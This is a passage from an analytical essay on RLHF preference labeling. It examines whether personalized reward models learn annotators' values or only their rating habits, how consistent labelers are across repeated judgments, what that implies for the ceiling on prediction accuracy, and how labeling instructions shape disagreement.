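### Two labelers who choose the longer answer

Two labelers might both pick the longer response 80% of the time for different reasons. The first likes detail. The second has noticed that the client usually accepts the longer response, and that choosing it saves reading both. In a Bradley–Terry model, both labelers have log-odds of 1.39 in favor of the longer response. A personalized reward model would learn the same thing about both, predict the longer response every time, and be right on 80% of held-out choices for each labeler.

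Both people then use a chatbot at home. The first still wants detail and prefers the longer of two answers 80% of the time. The second now reads the answers because the question is their own, so length no longer matters to them and they prefer the longer answer half the time. The same model, making the same predictions, is right 80% of the time for the first person and 50% for the second.

| Test | Likes detail | Uses length as a shortcut |
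|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-back labels from the job | 80% | 80% |
| Same answer when a pair is repeated | 68% | 68% |
| Choice when the longer response is only padded | mostly the shorter | mostly the longer |
| Accuracy in ordinary use | 80% | 50% |

Neither of the first two tests distinguishes the labeler who has a taste from the one who uses a shortcut. The 68% figure comes from the earlier formula for test–retest agreement. Repeating the comparisons would expose a labeler who guesses, but one who uses a shortcut can be as consistent as one who follows a taste. The padded pairs do distinguish the two, provided that the first labeler likes detail rather than length itself.

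Personalization harms the second person. The model gives the longer answer a probability of 80% when the truth is 50%, for an average penalty of 0.92, while giving every answer 50% would result in a penalty of only 0.69. A chat model trained on these scores would also lengthen its answers for someone who doesn't benefit from the extra text. If half of a dataset's labelers resembled the second person, a developer who measured 80% on the job would get 65% from users.

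Real labelers presumably fall between the two, though no study reports the proportions. Researchers have shown that labelers' records contain stable habits and have measured the size of some.

### How people use a rating scale

One habit is easy to measure. Some people give most responses between 60 and 80 out of 100, while others use the whole scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrected for this in the ratings of 1,394 PRISM participants. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. The method starts from a pooled reward model's score $r$ for a response and assumes that participant $j$ turns it into a rating by a straight line:

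$$\text{rating} = \alpha_j r + \beta_j + \text{noise}$$

The offset $\beta_j$ is the participant's baseline, and the slope $\alpha_j$ is the number of points they add for each unit of reward. Participants gave between 6 and 144 ratings, and a line fitted to six ratings is unreliable. PEBS therefore moves each person's line toward the average line. The share of a person's own estimate that it keeps is

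$$\omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true values across people and $V_j$ is the uncertainty about this person. Raj estimates that offsets vary between people with a standard deviation of about 11 points, and that single ratings scatter by about 23.5 points around the average line. With those figures, a participant with 6 ratings keeps 56% of their own offset, and one with 50 ratings keeps 91%.

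Using one line for all participants, the typical error in predicting a new rating was 25.52 points. A separate line for each participant reduced it to 23.73, and PEBS reduced it to 23.33, which is 8.58% below the common line. So a participant's ID carries some stable information. But the pooled model picked the preferred response in 68.34% of pairs both with and without PEBS.

The two accuracies have to be equal because a straight line with a positive slope never changes the order of two numbers, so PEBS can't change which response the model expects somebody to prefer. For example, if the reward model gives two responses scores of 1.5 and 0.5, a participant with an offset of 60 and a slope of 5 would rate them 67.5 and 62.5. Another participant, with an offset of 40 and a slope of 12, would rate them 58 and 46. Their ratings are far apart, but both rate the first response higher. One of the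 1,394 participants had a slightly negative slope, which didn't affect the measured accuracy.

Raj then shuffled the reward scores so that they no longer matched the responses. The gain from personal offsets remained, because an offset requires only a person's average rating, but the gain from slopes disappeared, because a slope describes how a person's ratings change with the reward. Offsets alone had reduced the error by 7.46%, roughly seven eighths of the full 8.58% reduction, so most of the improvement comes from knowing whether a person tends to give high or low ratings. A study that reported only the 8.58% could easily present it as success in learning individual preferences.

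A participant's high average rating may reflect the prompts they wrote rather than a habit of rating generously. Someone who asked for recipes, for example, may have received better answers than someone who asked about abortion. When Raj ran a stricter test, predicting ratings for a whole conversation that the method had not seen, the improvement fell to 5.88%. About a third of the original gain therefore seems to have come from what the ratings in one conversation had in common, such as the topic or the participant's mood, rather than from anything lasting about the person.

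The slopes are harder to interpret. Raj attributes their variation mainly to differences in values, because it is much larger than the noise in people's ratings. That rules out chance, but it doesn't show whether someone with a steep slope shares the average participant's tastes or simply uses more of the scale.

Raj also checked whether demographics could account for the differences by comparing offsets and slopes across age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency. After a correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and offset remained, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. Knowing someone's demographic groups therefore can't replace knowing how they rate. Values may still play a part, since people in the same demographic group often hold different values.

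Scale habits distort preference pairs less than they distort ratings, because the offset cancels out when one person rates both responses. The slope remains and affects how confident a Bradley–Terry model should be. PEBS reduced the average penalty on held-out pairs by 5.7%, and the benefit was concentrated in a minority of participants. Unlike these scale habits, the length shortcut favors one response over the other, so it changes the choice.

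A single offset per rater may also be too simple. Psychologists have long used the Rasch model to separate a rater's severity from the difficulty of what they rate. *Rating the Raters* (2026) extends it with a term for each combination of rater and question, and applies it to nine language models that rated texts for hate speech on ten questions. In 30 of the 90 combinations, the ratings differed significantly from what the rater's general severity predicted. A rater can be strict on one question and lenient on another, and a personalization method could wrongly treat that pattern as a preference.

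### What annotator vectors record

*Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) introduced AART (Annotator Aware Representations for Texts), a method that learns a vector for each annotator. It adds this vector to the text's vector to predict the label that the annotator would assign. An extra term in the training objective moves two annotators' vectors together when they give a text the same label, and apart when they don't.

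To see what the vectors had learned, Mokhberian and colleagues added sixteen synthetic annotators to each of three datasets covering offensive tweets, irony and toxicity. Eight always gave the majority's label, and eight always gave a different one. After training, a plot of the vectors clearly separated the two groups. The real annotators' vectors also spread out according to how often the annotators agreed with the majority.

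The synthetic dissenters' labels depended only on what the majority had said, not on any views about offensiveness or irony, yet the method placed them toward the same side as real people who often disagree. Real people might disagree because they hold an unpopular opinion, misunderstood the question, or weren't paying attention. A developer can't tell which from a vector that mainly records agreement with the majority. The separation also comes partly from the training objective, which pushes apart people who disagree. Mokhberian and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish noise from natural disagreement.

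Even simpler information can improve predictions. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, gave annotators two kinds of vector. One is learned freely for each ID, as in P-RLHF. The other is the average of the vectors for the labels that the person gave to other texts, so all it contains about the person is how often they used each label. With the language model BERT, the two kinds performed as follows:

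| Task | Text only | With label-frequency vector | With ID vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a text | 47.1% | 62.9% | 60.2% |
| Emotion in a comment | 63.0% | 68.5% | 70.0% |
| Funnier of two texts | 54.3% | 56.7% | 58.2% |
| Offensiveness of a tweet | 75.1% | 76.7% | 75.7% |

The label-frequency vector achieved most of the ID vector's gain on emotion and humor, and a larger gain than the ID vector on sentiment and offensiveness. The humor task is the most relevant to preference data because people also compare two texts in it, choosing the first, the second or a tie. If the order of the texts was arbitrary, a person's label frequencies show only whether they favor a position or often declare ties, and nothing about their sense of humor. These frequencies still raised accuracy by 2.4 points. The ID vector added another 1.5 points, which may well reflect differences in what people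 find funny.

Deng and colleagues found that annotators' label-frequency vectors formed a spectrum in the offensive-tweet data, which concern Black Lives Matter, the 2020 election and Covid-19. They suggest that the spectrum may reflect political beliefs. But the task has only two labels, and an average of two vectors always lies on the line between them, so the plot would show a spectrum whatever the cause. An annotator's place on it depends only on the share of tweets they called offensive, which could reflect their politics or how strictly they interpret the word. The sentiment data offer better support for a link between the vectors and annotators' backgrounds, since demographic features differed between the clusters in those data.

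Neither kind of vector helped for new annotators. Accuracy on sentiment fell from 43.9% to 40.8% with ID vectors and to 37.0% with label-frequency vectors.

*Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) makes a similar comparison for moral judgments of texts. A model that learned only each annotator's lean toward certain labels performed about as well as a simple count of how often the annotator used them. The paper argues that the learned leans still contain meaningful structure that the counts miss. In one moral category, for example, one annotator favored the label for caring and avoided the label for harm. Such a lean could well be moral, but it could also reflect how much evidence the annotator requires before using a label, and the paper found that an annotator's leans differ between categories.

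If vectors captured people's distinctive values, predictions should improve for people who had supplied more labels. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested this on 46 datasets with 15 prediction methods. Within a dataset, the number of labels a person had given made no significant difference to the error on that person, but how much they agreed with others did. For someone whose disagreement with others was one standard deviation above average, the squared error was higher by 2.5% of the squared rating range. On a 0–100 scale, that would raise a typical error of 23 points to about 28.

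These methods therefore work best for the people who need them least. This may be because unusual tastes are hard to learn or because dissenters answer partly at random. Lowmanstone and colleagues can't separate these explanations because their study is only correlational. They point out that dataset creators who want accurate models could write guidelines that increase agreement. This would make labelers easier to predict, but could do so by removing the differences that personalization is meant to serve.

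An earlier comparison seems to contradict the finding about quantity. Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2024), in *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling*, drew about 3,000 subsamples from seven datasets and found that the number of labels per annotator mattered more than anything else they varied. Both results can hold because Sarumi and colleagues compared whole datasets, while Lowmanstone and colleagues compared people within a dataset. A model trained on more labels from everyone can learn better vectors in general. But offsets and label frequencies are quick to learn (PEBS needed only five ratings to beat the average line), so further labels from one person may add little.

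One of the seven datasets comes closer to observing people outside paid work. Its "annotators" are unpaid members of a Reddit forum who judge whether somebody behaved badly in a dispute, with no employer assigning them cases or written criteria. Their posts elsewhere on Reddit are also available. Sarumi and colleagues tried to predict their verdicts from vectors based on those posts, but a plain ID token often did better. Perhaps general writing is a poor guide to moral judgment. Or the token may encode how often each person says "guilty", which would make its better score less interesting.

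### Consistent habits where taste matters little

Stable differences also appear in tasks that leave little room for values. In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), workers named the unstated logical link between two pieces of text. One worker favored labels for comparison, and another favored labels for cause and condition. Two others favored "no relation", which the paper's model had trouble reproducing, and it had particular difficulty with workers who were inconsistent on uncertain cases. Few people care how often texts express comparison, so these preferences more likely reflect how the workers understood the categories than their values.

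Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, used shuffled IDs to test whether each person has consistent habits when explaining their labels. They studied two tasks with four annotators each. In one, annotators decided whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other, they rated how closely two questions match in meaning, from −5 to 5. Chen and colleagues measured 20 features of each written explanation, including its length, its use of words such as "might" and "should", and how much it quoted. They then randomly reassigned each item's four explanations among the annotators 5,000 times.

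On the first task, annotator identity explained 3.9% of the variation in an average feature, compared with 0.6% after shuffling. On the second, the figures were 12.9% and 0.7%. Chance would produce differences this large about once in 5,000 tries. The shuffling took place within items, so subject matter can't explain these differences.

On the first task, a classifier named the right annotator from a single explanation 56.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When Chen and colleagues averaged 50 explanations by one person, it was right 96.4% of the time. Averaging helps because the content of individual items cancels out while the person's habits remain. A method can therefore identify a labeler from a long record even when no single choice reveals much.

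The habits also showed up in the labels. On the second task, one annotator gave low scores to 59% of the question pairs, while another gave high scores to 79% of the same pairs. This large, consistent disagreement about whether questions mean the same thing may come from different ideas of what counts as a match, or from different ways of using an 11-point scale. With only four annotators per task, the study can't show how common such habits are, but within these groups the IDs carried a lot of information, hardly any of it about what the annotators would want from a chatbot.

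## Whether labelers give the same answer twice

Of 100 labelers, 73 preferred the thorough answer to the brief one. This could mean that each labeler has a fixed preference, or that each picks the thorough answer 73% of the time. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two, because people with fixed preferences would always repeat their choice, while the others would give the same answer twice only about 61% of the time ($0.73^2 + 0.27^2$). Comparing different people would not help, since two picked at random would agree roughly 60% of the time in either case.

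If labelers have stable individual differences, they should therefore agree with themselves more often than they agree with each other on the same pairs. If they don't, a personalization method has nothing to learn from the worker IDs. Researchers rarely collect the repeated answers needed to check this. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on language processing and found that few studies report how often annotators agree with themselves over time.

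### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Survey researchers met this problem long before chat models. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same political questions in interviews years apart. On several issues, a person's first answer was a poor guide to the next. Converse concluded that many of the answers were non-attitudes, given by people who had no opinion on the question. On one issue, his data fit a model in which some people had a fixed opinion and everyone else answered at random. Later researchers suggested that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. They also found that answers shift considerably when a survey offers "I don't know".

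Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a different kind of instability in gambling experiments they published in 1971. Participants considered two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a larger prize. Many chose the safer bet when they had to pick one, but put a higher price on the riskier bet when they priced each separately. Which bet they "preferred" depended on how the researchers asked. In a 1995 article, Slovic argued that people often have no complete ranking of the options in their heads, and instead build a "constructed preference" from whatever considerations come to mind as they answer.

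A labeler might choose the brief answer today and the thorough one tomorrow because they have no view and click something, or because they care about both time and completeness and happen to think of time today. A developer should treat these cases differently, because the second labeler's choices contain some information about what they value. If somebody picks response A in 75% of contexts, they have a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. The gambling experiments also suggest that the format of the task matters. PRISM participants rate responses on a scale, while most preference datasets record a choice between two, so the same person could seem to prefer different responses in the two formats.

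### Different scores for the same response

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of instability in existing data. To find cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice, they used a model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how closely the lists matched. On a scale where 1 means identical, they required a match of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

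| Dataset | Pairs of ratings compared | Inconsistent pairs | Median labeler's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in people's scores. If the shifts follow a bell curve, about 32% of them exceed one standard deviation however consistent people are. A rate near a third is therefore weak evidence that people are unusually inconsistent, although 15 points is a noticeable difference on such a scale.

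The two PRISM percentages are hard to reconcile. If only a fifth of all pairs were inconsistent, the typical participant would be unlikely to contradict themselves more than half the time. According to an appendix, earlier drafts reported that 26.55% of PRISM participants had at least one inconsistency. By that count, the median rate would be 0%, because most participants had no inconsistencies.

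The median seems to come from a much larger pool. The same appendix lists 43,933 PRISM pairs at the 0.9 threshold, 54.9% of them inconsistent. The procedure described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) would produce a pool of about this size. Up to four models answered each of the 8,011 opening prompts, and the participant rated every answer. That alone gives roughly 42,000 pairs in which one person rated different answers to the same prompt. If the larger pool consists mostly of such pairs, the 56.4% mainly shows that participants gave different scores to different answers, as they were asked to. The inconsistency rate in the larger pool also stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical, as one would expect if the differences come from the answers.

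The 19.9% is therefore the better estimate for PRISM, but it too includes some responses that were not quite the same. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 65 involved identical responses to identical prompts, and in 44 of those the responses also came from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues studied these 44 closely and found that the scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with a mean of 35. In the most striking case, one participant wrote "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

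Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Mean gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 points | A correct answer about burying a geocache, rated 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 points | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 31.0 points | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
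| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 points | Agreement with a statement about people who lead insurrections, rated 63 and 85 |

They use "measurement artifact" narrowly, for signs that a participant misunderstood the task or didn't read the response.

These categories are interpretations, since nobody asked the participants why their scores had changed. Ghafouri and colleagues judged the type of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, whether several standards could apply, and whether anybody could plausibly hold a preference about the content, and combined these judgments without a fixed rule. All 18 cases with generic content such as greetings ended up as non-attitudes, which they count as evidence that the categories capture something real. But they had used the type of content, and their view that nobody has preferences about greetings, to assign the categories.

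The 44 cases also can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent, as they acknowledge. An estimate would also require the number of identical responses that participants rated consistently. The finding that 57% are non-attitudes applies only to these 44 cases, from a dataset of more than 68,000 ratings.

In some of these cases, the participant may have rated two identical replies at the same time. After the opening turn, PRISM showed participants two responses from the same model side by side, and a model can easily produce the same short reply twice. One case is a reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", rated 100 and 50, and few people would type that sentence in two separate conversations. The participant may have marked one copy down to separate them, or moved only one slider. In four of the nine examples that Ghafouri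 and colleagues print, one score is exactly 50. If this explanation is right, such scores reflect the interface more than the lack of an opinion. Even the true repeats were probably close together, since the whole PRISM task took 70 minutes on average.

Participants used a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" that showed no numbers, so they could not have reproduced a score exactly. Kirk and colleagues warn that each person's own ratings on such a scale are noisy. An imprecise slider can't explain a shift from 10 to 100, but a change in the participant's mood or standard between conversations might. Such a change, like a habit of rating generously, largely cancels out in a preference pair, so unstable ratings don't directly imply unstable choices.

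### Similar requests, different harm ratings

*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains no exact repeats. Its 100 paid participants each rated the same 150 prompts once, in random order. They imagined that an AI assistant gave a helpful and accurate answer to each prompt, and rated from 0 to 100 how harmful that would be. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts among the 150. One researcher judged three pairs equivalent and decided which prompt in each of the other four ought to seem more harmful.

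The three equivalent pairs gave 281 pairs of ratings, and in 16.7% of them the same person's scores were more than 30 points apart:

| Request | People | Mean scores | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses | 90 | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to tamper with a nuclear reactor's boron controls | 91 | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

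One person rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a preference constructed from surface wording, because one prompt contains the phrase "ignoring alarms" and the other "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". But the participants as a group rated the first prompt 15 points higher, so the two may not be equivalent. Li, Mire and colleagues had created their prompts by using a language model to write 11 versions of each request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and had kept at most two. Two prompts that look like rewordings of each other may have come from different points on that range.

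The app prompts are better evidence of instability. Their average ratings were almost the same, yet more than a fifth of participants changed their rating by over 30 points. The content evidently matters too, since hardly anyone changed their rating that much on the Goldman Sachs questions, which almost everyone considered harmless.

The overall figure of 240 inconsistent pairs of ratings in 673 is misleading because it includes every difference of at least 15 points, even on the four pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues expected to differ. On those four, about 106 pairs of ratings differed by more than 15 points in the predicted direction. So in more than two fifths of the supposed inconsistencies, participants noticed a difference that the researchers had also noticed.

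A narrower, more informative count in the same paper includes the 47 large differences on equivalent pairs and 31 cases in which somebody rated the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher, for a total of 78, or 11.6%. One of the 31 participants gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Those ratings are hard to explain by any view about harm, though the person may have misread one of the prompts. In a follow-up survey of 15 people with two reworded pairs, two people (about 13%) shifted by at least 15 points.

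### What happens when inconsistent labelers are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent labelers reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. This would matter to a developer who uses such verdicts to decide what a model should refuse. However, the filter does not use repeated answers. It uses a ratio for each person $a$ and each theme $t$, such as child harm or privacy:

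$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{average variance of random sets of } a\text{'s ratings}}$$

The random sets contain as many prompts as the theme does. A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most people's ratios were below 1.

This ratio is a poor measure of whether people contradict themselves. Prompts on the same theme differ in severity, and PluriHarms includes such differences by design. A participant who gives 95 to every prompt about child safety gets a lower ratio for that theme than one who rates a parent's question differently from a predator's, even though the second participant may well give the same ratings again a week later.

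The half of participants with lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, and the correlation between a person's ratio and mean rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases verdicts toward being permissive. Part of this relationship may result from how the ratio is measured, because if someone rates everything in a serious theme close to 100, their ratings within that theme can't vary much.

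The researchers counted reversed verdicts by repeatedly drawing five participants per prompt and taking the majority view, with a rating of 50 as the dividing line. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The reported 18.6% matches neither result but is close to the two combined, which is 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Removing the less consistent participants therefore seems to reverse about one verdict in nine, rather than almost one in five.

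Some of those reversals would have occurred anyway. Li, Mire and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, and a random half of the participants would sometimes reach a different verdict on these. Ghafouri and colleagues report no comparison with a random half, so it is unclear how many of the 17 reversals are related to inconsistency.

They also tried to predict people's ratios from age, education, politics, psychological traits and other characteristics, and found almost no relationship. The ratios varied smoothly, with no separate group of bad labelers. If true inconsistency follows the same pattern, a lab could not avoid it by recruiting different people and would have to repeat questions to find it.

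### Objections and replies

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that better statistical models could account for the instability, for example by estimating how reliable each labeler is. They reply that a single reliability score doesn't distinguish non-attitudes, which contain no information about values, from constructed preferences, which contain some. This is a good reason to collect more than a reliability score. They also reply that the instability leans toward permissive ratings, but this depends on the questionable ratio above.

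Ghafouri and colleagues argue that random errors average out over many labels but systematic errors do not. This is their reply to a more practical objection, that existing training works well because errors average out. The objection is also weaker for personalization, because a personal vector has to rely much more on one person's labels.

Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items in a 10,000-label job would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per labeler, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. That would expose a labeler who guesses, but it would give only a rough estimate of an individual's consistency. If a labeler's true rate of agreement with their own earlier answers is 80%, an estimate from 20 repeats has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

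Inattention is a simpler explanation for much of the evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that people who pass attention checks are also inconsistent, and that inconsistency depends on wording and content. Li, Mire and colleagues excluded from PluriHarms the eight people who failed any of three attention checks. The rest rated clearly harmful prompts 92 on average and clearly harmless ones 7, so they evidently weren't answering at random. But someone can pass three checks and still skim a few of the other prompts in a task that took about an hour. Difficult or ambiguous prompts require closer reading, so inconsistency caused by inattention would also depend on content.

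One remaining objection is that human feedback may become less important as labs train on answers a program can check. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that human judgments still matter for safety training, personalization and evaluation. They concede the other objection, that nobody knows how common these problems are or how much they affect finished models. For example, they leave open whether filtering out inconsistent labelers would improve a reward model.

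Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that repeating questions also has a limit, because a labeler who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can pass every consistency test.

### The same comparisons three days later

Slider ratings are only an indirect guide to preference pairs, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a direct retest of pairwise choices. Its 87 paid participants compared two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal details and one without. They could rate either response much better or slightly better, or rate the two about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

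The labelers preferred the same response both times in 51 of the 75 comparisons (68.0%). They chose the same response again in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called it much better (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better (58.6%). The researchers therefore tested their models only on the strong preferences. With so few comparisons, the difference of 15 percentage points could easily be due to chance, though it makes sense that stronger preferences would be more stable.

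The result is surprisingly low for people judging answers to their own questions, especially as the researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially. People can be much more consistent when judging something other than preference. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw some of the pairs again after a substantial delay, in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. This test is more lenient, since two random ratings would fall within one point of each other 52% of the time. The finding still suggests that people can judge a named property of two texts more reliably than they can say which text they prefer.

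### The ceiling on prediction

The probability $p$ that a person gives their more common answer can differ from pair to pair, but the earlier formula for test–retest agreement, $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, used the same $p$ for every pair. The formula still holds for each pair separately if the person chooses one of the two responses each time and the second choice is independent of the first.

The ceiling on accuracy, $C$, is the average of $p$ over all people and pairs. Test–retest agreement, $T$, is the average of $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. The same $T$ can go with different ceilings, depending on how much $p$ varies. Two extreme cases both produce an agreement of 68%:

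| | All comparisons equally uncertain | Fixed preferences and coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| How people choose | They pick their usual answer 80% of the time | They are certain on 36% of comparisons and guess on 64% |
| Agreement with themselves | $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ | $0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.5 = 68\%$ |
| Best possible accuracy | 80% | $0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.5 = 68\%$ |

Every other case lies between these two. In general,

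$$T \le C \le \frac{1 + \sqrt{2T-1}}{2}$$

The lower limit holds because $p$ is at least $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ whenever $p$ is at least one half, and the two are equal only when the person is certain ($p = 1$) or guessing ($p = 1/2$). The upper limit is reached when $p$ is the same everywhere, since for a given level of agreement any variation in $p$ lowers its average.

Converse's two groups correspond to the lower limit of 68%, where a model can predict the fixed opinions perfectly and the random answers no better than chance. If people instead construct their preferences when asked, and lean toward the same response each time but sometimes choose the other, the ceiling is closer to the upper limit of 80%. Researchers can't tell from the retest alone where the ceiling lies between these limits. They would have to ask the same people about the same pairs many times.

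*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports as its main result that its best model predicted strong preferences with 72.8% accuracy, which it describes as approaching the retest consistency of 73.9%. But by the same reasoning, a consistency of 73.9% means the best possible accuracy could be anywhere between 74% and 85%. The model might be close to that limit or as much as 12 percentage points below it.

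These figures are rough. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the margin of error would put agreement between about 57% and 78%, and the ceiling between 57% and 87%. The true uncertainty is larger because the comparisons came from only ten people, who chose to return and may have been more conscientious than the rest.

Ties could also make a big difference. The researchers counted a comparison as consistent only if the person preferred the same response both times. Someone who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" would seem to count as inconsistent, though they had not reversed their preference. The paper does not report how many second answers were ties, but 18% of judgments in the main dataset were. If the second session had the same share, people repeated about 83% of their two-way choices, and the ceiling for those choices would be between 83% and 91%.

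The independence assumption may fail too. Some participants probably remembered their earlier answers after three days, which would make them look more consistent than they were. Others may have had a good reason to change their minds. One participant had asked when to work on a presentation due the next day, and an answer was no longer useful three days later.

The 68% can't be applied to other datasets either. Under the same assumptions, labelers can't agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves on the same pairs. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so by this reasoning they must have been more consistent than the ten people in the retest, perhaps because they had easier comparisons or had passed a screening test. They had almost no stable differences for a model to learn if they would have repeated 73% of their own choices, but considerable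 differences if they would have repeated 90%.

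## Disagreement produced by the instructions

A labeler who judges every pair the same way a week later is applying a stable standard, but that standard may be the one they think the instructions describe rather than their own. Two labelers who understand the instructions differently can each be consistent and still disagree. A personalization method will then record them as users with different tastes.

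### Whose judgment does the lab want?

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne separates three jobs a labeler might be doing. In "extension", labelers apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge themselves. In "evidence", they tell the designers something the designers don't know, which may be a fact, such as whether a dosage is right, or a community's standards, such as whether people would find a joke offensive. In "authority", labelers help decide how the model should behave, because they represent the public and the designers have agreed to give their decisions weight.

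| The labeler's job | A question that fits it | What a dissenting label suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | Which response best fits company policy? | The labeler misjudged what the designers want |
| Give evidence about a fact | Given what you know, is this true? | Somebody is mistaken |
| Give evidence about a community | Would most people find this offensive? | The community is divided, or the labeler misjudged it |
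| Exercise authority | Should the system be able to produce this? | The labeler wants something different |

Suppose a labeler dislikes exclamation marks and the designers want a cheerful tone. If the labeler's role is to extend the designers' judgment, choosing the cheerful response is doing the job well. The labeler's own preference counts in its own right only in the authority role. Polling is a partial exception, because researchers can ask a representative sample of a community for their own views, but each view matters only as evidence of the community's standards.

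Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and selected labelers who agreed with them. He classifies Anthropic's early work as evidence because the company chose workers for the quality of their conversations and hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd". His example of authority is jury learning, a research method in which a developer chooses whose labels determine a classifier's output, and in what proportions.

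Many instructions leave unclear whose standards labelers should apply. InstructGPT's contractors had to judge whether responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they could have applied company policy, their own sense of these words or the community's. He calls the result fragmentation and suggests, without offering measurements, that it may partly explain why labelers so often disagree. Two people with identical tastes will leave different records under their worker IDs if one guesses what OpenAI wants and the other chooses what they like.

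### Rules or personal views

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), who study hate speech, had already drawn a similar distinction in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They call a labeling task descriptive if it encourages labelers to give their own views, and prescriptive if it asks them to apply one view set out in guidelines. Researchers need descriptive labels to learn what people find hateful, while social media companies need prescriptive ones to enforce their content policies. Facebook's guidelines for moderators, for example, ran to 300 pages. Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets are neither descriptive nor prescriptive, because their creators never decided what to do about labelers' own views.

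They randomly divided 60 labelers into three groups of 20, who all judged the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Instructions | How often two labelers agreed | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (with detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (with a short definition only) | 72.5% | 0.15 |

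Fleiss' kappa is 0 when people agree as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. It is low for the personal question and the short definition because one label was much more common than the other, so people would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance.

Detailed guidelines reduced disagreement between two labelers from about 26% to 6%. The short definition did not reduce it, and labelers given it disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their personal feelings. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with few rules rely on their own views. That is plausible, but each person judged each post only once, so some of the disagreement may have been due to chance. Detailed rules would also reduce chance disagreement, by giving an answer to people who had no opinion.

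Detailed guidelines are the worst kind of instructions for personalization, because labelers who follow them closely reveal little about themselves. Katya's second project, grading conversations for a client, had prescriptive guidelines of this kind.

### One word, several meanings

Preference labelers are often asked to judge whether a response is "helpful", or a similar word, with little guidance on what the word covers. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this problem in terms from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. Psychometricians distinguish a construct, which they want to measure, from an indicator, such as a survey question, which they use to measure it. A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same construct in everyone. "Helpful" lacks this property if one labeler takes it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable,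 and their answers then differ because they interpret the word differently.

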